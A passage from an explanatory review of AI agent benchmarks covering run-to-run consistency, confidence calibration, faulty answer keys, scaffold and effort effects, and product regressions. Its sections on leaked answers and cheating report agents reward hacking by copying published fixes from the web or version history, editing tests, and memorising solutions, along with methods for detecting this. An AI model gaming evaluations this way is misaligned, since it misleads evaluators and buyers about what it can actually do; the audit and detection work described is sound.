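*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a result. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, each did the tasks five times in Codex. The more accurate models were also more consistent, both in their results and in the number of tokens they used. But the average pass rate was 93%, and a model that passes almost every run has little room for its results to vary, which could explain much of the link between accuracy and consistent results. Five models from one company are also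 a small sample.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) offers stronger evidence that better models are more consistent. It ran two OpenAI models, Luna and the more capable Sol, three times each on the same set of system failures and asked them to find the cause of each failure. Sol's advantage came mostly from solving in every run cases that Luna solved only in some. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, but the share solved in some runs and missed in others was 7% or 8%, compared with 32% to 36% for Luna.

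Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones from the same family, or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task and so varies more between runs. On the business workflows, the ranking by average success differed from the ranking by pass^20. Accuracy and consistency often rise together, but a buyer choosing between two agents can't infer one from the other.

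### Whether stated confidence predicts success

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could flag the runs that had gone wrong. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still not do this. If it succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every success came with higher confidence than every failure.

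Early models in the Princeton study were often overconfident. Calibration has since improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but mostly worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, barely better than chance.

The rise in predictability from 0.57 to 0.81 is therefore less useful than it looks. An agent that succeeds 77% of the time and always reports 77% confidence gets a Brier score of 1 − 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.82, slightly above the 0.81 average of the five most accurate agents. Those five have largely stopped overstating their overall chances of success, but by this measure their confidence reports are no more informative than giving the same number every time.

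Faulty tests can make calibration look worse than it is, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer loses points when the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 airline tasks with known errors, calibration on the airline tasks improved for almost all agents.

On CORE-Bench, the agents passed 93% of their runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. If a laboratory had a person check every result with a stated confidence below 50%, that person would review a lot of correct work. The agents reported lower confidence when more shell commands failed, but Nadgir and colleagues found no correlation between failed commands and failed tasks. Commands often fail while an agent is installing old research software, and the agent usually fixes the problem.

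None of the five CORE-Bench agents gave confidence ratings that separated its successes from its failures better than chance. That result rests on few failures, about 14 per agent at a 93% pass rate if every run covered all 39 tasks. The wording of the question may also contribute. Rabanser and colleagues' confidence prompts ask the agent to consider whether it met errors along the way, and a similar prompt on CORE-Bench would direct the agent's attention to the wrong evidence.

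Developers could also estimate confidence by having a second model read the trajectory or by training a separate predictor. Rabanser and colleagues tested self-reports because people who use a frontier model through its ordinary interface usually can't see its internal probabilities.

### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) investigates why agents perform inconsistently on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent running GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, and about 36% all ten times. So on roughly two tasks in five, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

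Removing the randomness in how a model picks its tokens had mixed effects on three smaller open models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still solved many tasks only some of the time. Making each model follow one fixed plan in every run did not consistently help either.

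The researchers then changed the conditions for three stronger models. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three attempts.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of the runs | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after being told only that the result was wrong | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
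| Retries after being told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Many OSWorld tasks can reasonably be read in more than one way, and the grader accepts only some of those readings. An agent that interprets the request differently each time will therefore pass some runs and fail others. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's score by 12 points. Part of the apparent unreliability comes from incomplete requests.

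These gains are an upper estimate of what a product could achieve. The researchers could see the grading scripts when they wrote the clearer instructions, and the simulated user who explained what was wrong also had information from the grader. A real user knows what they want but may not notice when the agent gets it wrong. An agent could still get some of the same benefit by asking a question before acting.

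Differences in strategy also contribute to the variation between runs. The researchers had a model compare an agent's earlier runs and write a plan based on what had worked. After two rounds, starting from the clearer instructions, GPT-5's score rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The method relied on knowing which earlier runs had succeeded, which a company would have to work out itself.

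### Randomness from the simulated customer

The simulated customer in τ-bench words its replies differently from run to run, so eight attempts at the same task are eight somewhat different conversations. Some failures may result from errors by the simulated customer rather than the agent.

The simulated customer's errors could lower pass^k substantially. Barres and colleagues found that these errors ruined 12% of the retail conversations in τ²-Bench. A faultless agent's pass^8 would be 88% if the errors always ruined the same tasks, but only about 36% (0.88⁸) if they struck at random. The true limit lies between the two. GPT-4o was tested with an earlier version of the simulator, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but its pass^8 of under 25% probably understates its consistency.

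The simulated customer can't account for all of the inconsistency between runs. In the basic OSWorld runs, which had no simulated user, GPT-5 succeeded at least once on more than twice as many tasks as it solved every time. Agents' results also varied on GAIA and CORE-Bench, which have no simulated customer either.

Some of this variation belongs in a test of a customer-service agent, because real customers vary too and the agent has to reach the right result each time. But if a simulated customer gives the wrong order number because the model playing the part departed from its script, the fault is in the benchmark. To tell the two apart, testers have to read the failed conversations or replay the same customer messages to the agent, although the replayed messages stop making sense once the agent asks something unexpected.

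## Audits of the benchmarks: faulty tasks, leaked answers and cheating

Running a task eight times doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. An agent that does the job correctly fails all eight runs, and its record looks the same as that of an agent that can't do the job. An agent can also pass every run by looking up the answer. Since 2025, auditors have found faults of one kind or the other in most of the agent benchmarks they checked. In a few cases they also rescored the agents without the fault, which shows roughly how much it had changed the scores.

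### Wrong answer keys at the airline

Princeton's HAL team publishes its results for τ-bench's airline tasks twice, once for all 50 tasks and once without the 24 that have known faults. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of fault. Some answer keys contain a plain mistake, such as the wrong passenger details, so a correct booking can't match them. Others contradict the airline's policy by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Some requests are vague, and others are for dates already in the past, which no agent could carry out.

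The table compares the 13 agents' accuracy on the clean set with their accuracy on the full set, from *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21.3% | 32.1% |
| Average | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Highest | 58.8% | 83.1% |

The averages imply that the agents passed only about a quarter of the 24 faulty tasks. Here the faults mostly made agents look less capable than they were, though the faulty tasks may also have been harder, which would explain part of the difference from the clean tasks. The faults also narrowed the gap between the best and worst agents, which is 37.5 points on the full set and 51 on the clean one.

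A little algebra shows why. Suppose an agent really completes a share s of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share b of its correct work and accepts a share w of its failures. Its score is

score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)w

If a benchmark marks 10% of correct solutions wrong (b) and 40% of wrong solutions correct (w), an agent that completes 80% of the tasks scores 80%, because the two errors cancel. An agent that completes 50% scores 65%, and one that completes 95% scores 87.5%, so a real gain of 45 points shows up as 22.5. Errors that affect every agent equally therefore make progress look slower than it is. Leaked answers can have the opposite effect, because stronger agents may find and use more of them.

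### Passing by doing nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the unchanged original. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. The agent passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and beat an agent running GPT-4o.

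GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the 38% an agent would get by staying silent, so it must have failed some of the tasks that silence would have passed, perhaps because the customer talked it into a forbidden change. An agent that acts therefore isn't guaranteed the 38%, but a score in the thirties is still hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the agent passed.

Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like this to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers two main requirements. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. The silent agent shows that the airline tasks lack task validity. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent has completed the task. The specific checks include keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, clearing out leftover data between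 tasks, and writing a program that solves each task to prove that it is solvable. Zhu and colleagues also recommend investigating odd results in trial runs, because a seemingly easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible.

An audit of ten popular benchmarks found flaws in task validity (whether a task tests the intended skill) in seven, flaws in outcome validity (whether the score reflects actual success) in seven, and gaps in how results were reported in all ten. On WebArena, a test of using websites, loose text matching inflated scores by about 5%. On KernelBench, where models write code for graphics processors, weak test inputs overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

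Some newer benchmarks use the checklist from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) has agents try to improve on published machine-learning results in science. A separate agent scores the work on data the first agent never sees, and a third reads every trajectory for signs of gaming. The main checklist item it lacks is a comparison with human researchers.

A checklist that developers apply to their own tests is not an independent check. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch AI had begun publishing reviews of benchmarks in October 2026. Each review rates a benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to decide. Two weeks after the launch, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported one new verified rating, three flawed ones and four cases without enough information. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are across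 the field, but a buyer who sees a score on one of the four undecided benchmarks has no independent verdict on that benchmark. Epoch AI's own tests have problems too. Stewart mentions that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Eighteen months after releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that reject correct solutions and to models having seen some of the answers in training.

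The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

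| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for things nobody asked for | 18.8% | The issue describes one bug, and the tests check the fixes for three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The first example comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A correct fix would fail if its function name differed from the one in the test file, because the file would crash while loading. The second comes from the maths library SymPy, whose developers had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task included the description of only one of them.

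OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% defect rate applies to those tasks and not to the whole benchmark. The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that solved every task except these would score 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, which means it failed only 25 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Some of the hidden requirements can probably be guessed from the surrounding code, but it is hard to believe that all of them can. The most likely explanation for the rest is that the model had memorized the original fixes.

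GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the new line of code for a task, and where it belonged, from the task's ID number alone. All three had clearly seen some of the answers. It is less clear how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI's statement doesn't give the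 share of tasks each model remembered, and a model that has seen a fix might have been able to write it without having seen it.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites an earlier study of how exposure to similar code in training affects models' scores. On two older sets of short programming problems, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems most like a model's training data and those least like it. Memorisation may not account for the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier.

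### Five months with the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its checks had found fewer leaked answers there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so both counts could be low.

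Some of the faults raise scores and others lower them. By the engineers' labels, the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks is that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. In about another 25%, the tests are too strict or the instructions omit or misstate what the tests require. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the entire set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of this second kind of fault, which agrees fairly well with the engineers' figure.

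OpenAI published its totals but not its verdict on each task, and Ganhotra objects that this prevents outsiders from rescoring old results without the broken tasks. He argues for a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would have to report what reviewers removed, which hidden requirements the tests contain and how they checked for leaks, and give a second score on the clean tasks. The two airline tables show how useful that second score can be.

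Developers sometimes add warnings to the scores they publish. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5, where the SWE-bench Pro score has a note about evidence of memorisation, and to a similar footnote from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7. Some developers also report scores on private benchmarks, whose answers are harder to leak. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4 on one called Expert-SWE, but disclosed nothing about the tasks or who had checked them.

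### When the answer is within reach

The software that runs a model can also leak answers during the test, without any cheating by the model. A few-shot scaffold shows the model some solved examples before it starts the real task. The scaffold that HAL used for τ-bench's airline tasks included examples from the test itself in its demonstration file. HAL removed all of that scaffold's results on 8 December 2025, according to the changelog in *TAU-bench Airline*.

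In other cases the agent looks for a shortcut. Because the grader checks only the result, the agent can pass by copying a published solution, editing the tests, or writing a program that returns the expected output only for the tested inputs. Evaluators call this cheating or reward hacking, although the instructions don't always forbid it. A programmer fixing a bug would reasonably check whether somebody had already fixed it.

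*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain of the code-editor company Cursor, measures how often an agent retrieves an existing fix on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor had a model read all 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without knowing which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent found the finished fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which the test environment had included by mistake. Of the successful runs, 63% relied on a retrieved fix.

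Cursor then deleted the history, blocked web access except to sites that supply software packages, and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a private benchmark and so has some interest in discrediting the public ones, but its own model's score fell more than Opus 4.8's.

Many of the successes counted in the 63% cheating rate apparently didn't depend on cheating. Opus 4.8 had about 637 successes and looked up the fix in roughly 400 of them. In the sealed test it had only about 100 fewer successes, which suggests it could have solved around three quarters of the looked-up tasks by itself. Even that drop may be partly due to the lack of online documentation, which real programmers use all the time.

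### Looking for cheating in the record

Reading hundreds of trajectories takes a long time, so evaluators mostly have a model read them and then check what it flags. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with running extra tests that the agent had never seen and with detecting changes to the test files. It used programming problems designed to make cheating easy. The model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and the extra tests added little. Evaluators can also plant tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that passes one has put the tests above the instructions.

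Reading the logs also turns up faults unrelated to cheating. Nadgir and colleagues used a model to search the logs of CORE-Bench Hard, an earlier, 45-task version of their test. The model checked whether agents marked as failing had been right and whether those marked as successful had done the work. It also looked for answers that were already in the files before the agent started. The model and the people who reviewed what it flagged found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that allowed a shortcut. Weaker agents had never got far enough to run into most of these problems, so a benchmark that looked sound when it was new can turn out to be faulty once agents improve. A search like this finds only the kinds of problems its instructions describe.

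How often agents cheat depends on the model and the prompt, so a single overall rate would not mean much. Jain found that sealing the test lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point, and that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough that METR could not get a usable time horizon for it.

Removing the opportunity to cheat is safer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says its runs have no network access and no version history from after the date of the issue. SWE-bench's developers have since also removed the later history from their test environments. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

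### Which gains survive correction

Cursor also ran its sealed test on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in other programming languages. The table gives each model's score at its highest reported setting.

| Model | Ordinary test | Sealed test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
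| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus gained 14.8 points between versions 4.6 and 4.8 on the ordinary test, but only 6.0 on the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress came from looking up answers, but the models did improve, and their ranking was the same on both tests. Rankings between companies are less robust. Composer 2.5 is ahead of both GPT models and Opus 4.6 on the ordinary test but behind all three on the sealed one.

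The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench barely changed after Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, so the strongest agents didn't need the shortcuts. The best agent scored 100% on the revised benchmark, and four others scored 97.4%. Two agents also scored 100% on 19 tasks drawn mostly from fields that the original didn't cover, such as physics and engineering.

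On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's sealed score of 73.0% is still more than three times the benchmark's first leading score of 23.3%, so most of the rise is real. The true gain may be even larger. If a quarter of the tasks reject correct work, an agent that looks nothing up and makes no lucky guesses can't score much above 75%, which Opus 4.8 has almost reached. A better model would then have little room to score higher without finding the answers elsewhere.

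## Experiments on the software around the model

Even a benchmark with correct answer keys and no leaks tests a model in a scaffold that customers may never use. Researchers can measure the scaffold's effect by keeping the model fixed and changing the software or settings around it.

### One model, several scaffolds

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 attempts in all. On CORE-Bench and a small version of SWE-bench Verified, they tested the same models in a scaffold built for the benchmark and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 20 of 24 comparisons, though it usually cost more. The most striking cost gap was on a web-browsing test, where GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy. Both the model and the scaffold differed,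 so the gap can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

The same team's *TAU-bench Airline* table lists 11 combinations of model and effort setting twice, presumably in two scaffolds. One entry for o4-mini at high effort scores 56% at a cost of $11.36, and the other scores 18% at $20.57. The lower-scoring entry cost more in eight of the 11 pairs. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of these tasks, so the scaffold probably hindered the model in the run that scored 18%.

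The best scaffold also depends on the model. Nadgir and colleagues tested three models on their 39 revised CORE-Bench tasks. They ran each model in its developer's own product (Codex or Claude Code), in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, and in CORE-Agent, which was built for the benchmark.

| Model | Developer's product | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
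| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

Reasoning settings differ somewhat between the cells, and Opus 4.6's three-task gain in CORE-Agent could be chance. GPT-5.4's drop from 37 tasks to 20 is too large to be chance. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data were broken, and GPT-5.4 looked up the paper's results on the web and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex, GPT-5.4 found out why the paper's program had crashed, changed one setting and finished the job. Opus 4.6 also encountered broken links in CORE-Agent, but repaired them and passed.

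Neither comparison measures how much the scores vary when the same scaffold is run again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added that control. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same rate as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

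OpenCode was an exception with two models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, probably because it doesn't ask the model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three open-weight models on 642 repaired tasks. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

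Most of the very large gaps involve a scaffold that researchers built for testing, while widely used coding scaffolds tend to score about the same. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, without a rerun for comparison. For a company choosing among established coding products, the model will probably still affect success rates more than the scaffold, but it is worth testing the chosen combination for faults like the cut-off replies.

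Scaffolds have a larger effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. But mini-SWE-agent, the lightest of the three, used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task among three scaffolds whose pass rates differed by at most eight points.

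### More reasoning effort

Most frontier models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. In Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 tests, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. They describe this in their abstract as "reducing accuracy", but the 21 include ties. Their high setting gave Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, less than half what Nadgir and colleagues later gave Opus 4.5.

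Newer models usually solve more tasks at higher effort, but not with every increase. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. When GPT-5.6 Sol was raised from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench 2.1, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. The model attempted each task only once per setting, and in a separate check with repeated runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. So the extra effort probably didn't make the model worse, but it brought no measurable gain.

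On SWE-bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every effort setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest setting to $1.24 at the highest, and the number of model calls roughly doubled. Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, so running it without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, found that more effort helped both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 complete tasks, and that low effort was Sonnet's most expensive setting per solved task.

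A higher effort setting can also inflate a score by making the agent search harder for leaked answers. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Sol read the finished fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. Sun and colleagues found that Sol's score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1% in a sealed test like Cursor's.

They suggest starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only after a failure. For Sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised the success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest setting. The comparison favours the retry method because it allows two attempts at hard tasks and uses the benchmark's own grader to detect when the first has failed. Outside a benchmark, the method is better suited to fixing bugs in code with good tests than to issuing refunds.

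More reasoning reduces an agent's failures to act more than its failures to hold back. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workdays with colleagues played by a language model. In one task, an agent at a television station failed to hold back when it offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. Across nine models, higher reasoning effort cut failures to do something required by 30% and failures to hold back by 10%. This difference is only borderline significant in one of the paper's analyses.

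### More tools to choose from

Tool definitions take up space in the context window. *The 99% Success Paradox* gives an example in which the definitions of 58 tools used about 55,000 tokens before the agent had done any work.

Choosing the right tool also gets harder as the number of tools grows. *HumanMCP* (2026) gave three small models 500 requests each and raised the number of available tools from 10 to 100. The share of correct choices fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for all three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%. These models are old, and the loss may be smaller in current ones.

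*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested an agent running a Qwen model with up to 2,000 tools. With every tool definition loaded, the agent completed nine of ten tasks at both 42 and 200 tools, but used nearly twice as many tokens at 200. At 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the context window and the agent completed none of the tasks. An agent that called the tools by writing code still completed nine, using about 14,000 tokens per task.

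A scaffold can instead search for the relevant tools and show the model only those, but the search may miss the right one. In the same study, the search found 65% of the needed tools in a catalogue of 200 and 44% in a catalogue of 2,000. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered accuracy, because near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamics calculators with slightly different assumptions, pushed the right tool out of the search results.

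Some drops in performance come from harder tasks rather than from having more tools. Agents in *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) did worse on desktop tasks that came with more tools, but agents that used only the mouse and keyboard also did worse on those tasks.

There is less direct evidence on the wording of tool descriptions. A model usually chooses a tool by its name and description, without seeing the code behind it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) argues that when several servers offer the same function, the model's choice depends mainly on the quality of the descriptions. If so, a company could lose calls to a competitor whose tool is equally good but more clearly described.

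Strong models may not need many tools for coding. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the shell in another, and Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hard tasks changed by no more than one task.

### When the context window fills up

When its context window is full, an agent can stop, summarise its history, cut old material, or search a store outside the window. mini-SWE-agent stops, which ended 11 of its 45 attempts at the hardest tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Code and OpenCode summarise, and each lost at most one attempt to a full window. The three scaffolds still scored similarly, because Claude Code and OpenCode also failed most of those 11 tasks.

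OpenAI's Codex asks the model to summarise the conversation, clears the window and starts again from the summary, a process also called compaction. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by the Codex team, reports that performance falls the more times a session is compacted, but gives no figure. The team changed Codex to avoid summarising summaries and added a warning about long conversations. But in the continuous SWE-bench Pro sessions, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with mostly raw history than with summaries.

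Selectively cutting an agent's context can help a lot when the context window is very small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a model with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the original scaffold and 72 with one that shortened older tool results as the window filled. The new scaffold also stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled, so shortening may not account for the whole gain.

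A searchable store can hold far more than any context window, but the agent has to find everything it needs there. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* tested this on 609 news articles, with questions that needed two to four facts from different articles. The top ten search results contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%. A search that independently finds each fact half the time would produce a similar gap, with an 87.5% chance of finding at least one of three facts and a 12.5% chance of finding all three.

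The table shows how often three models answered correctly when given either the ten search results or a long input that included every article with a needed fact and 20 other articles.

| Model | Search results | Needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The test used only 50 questions and favored the long input, which was certain to contain the evidence, while the search had to cover all 609 articles. In a fairer test, both methods covered the same 11 research papers. On 38 answerable questions, five models scored 5 to 13 points higher with the full papers than with the best search method.

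Retrieval was therefore the main bottleneck for the news questions, but not for every agent. In the simulated bank, GPT-5.2 failed most tasks even with the right documents.

### When a product gets worse and the model doesn't

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three faults in its servers. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for million-token inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised that to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and their later messages often went there too. The other two faults caused errors in choosing the next token, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

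Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, an ability that also raises benchmark scores.

Complaints about Codex that autumn had several causes, none of them large. Tibo describes slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, and the team recommended simpler setups.

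Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faulty changes that affected Claude Code and two related Anthropic products in spring 2026.

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium to reduce delays | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's idle time, with a bug that repeated the deletion every turn | 26 March to 10 April | The agent forgot why it had acted and repeated itself |
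| Instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic's API, which outside developers use to access the model directly, was unaffected. Benchmarking Opus 4.6 through the API during those weeks would not have revealed that the agent was worse in Claude Code.

Anthropic had tested the word limit for several weeks without seeing a loss, and found the 3% drop only later, with a broader set of evaluations. Drops of this size are easy to miss. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about five points or more. The deletion bug was even harder to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of Anthropic's own command-line sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version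 customers get.

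## Tests on real work graded by professional standards

An employer can test an agent on work its staff already do and grade the result by the standard it applies to them. Epoch AI did this in 2026 with its research, writing and design work. Other groups have graded agents by the standard of a paying client or an experienced colleague, and have reached very different verdicts on the same models.

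### A research group's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a first attempt, in February, to get an agent to do three tasks that Anson Ho, a senior researcher, picked from his own job. Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying on each task, and an output passed if he would use it.

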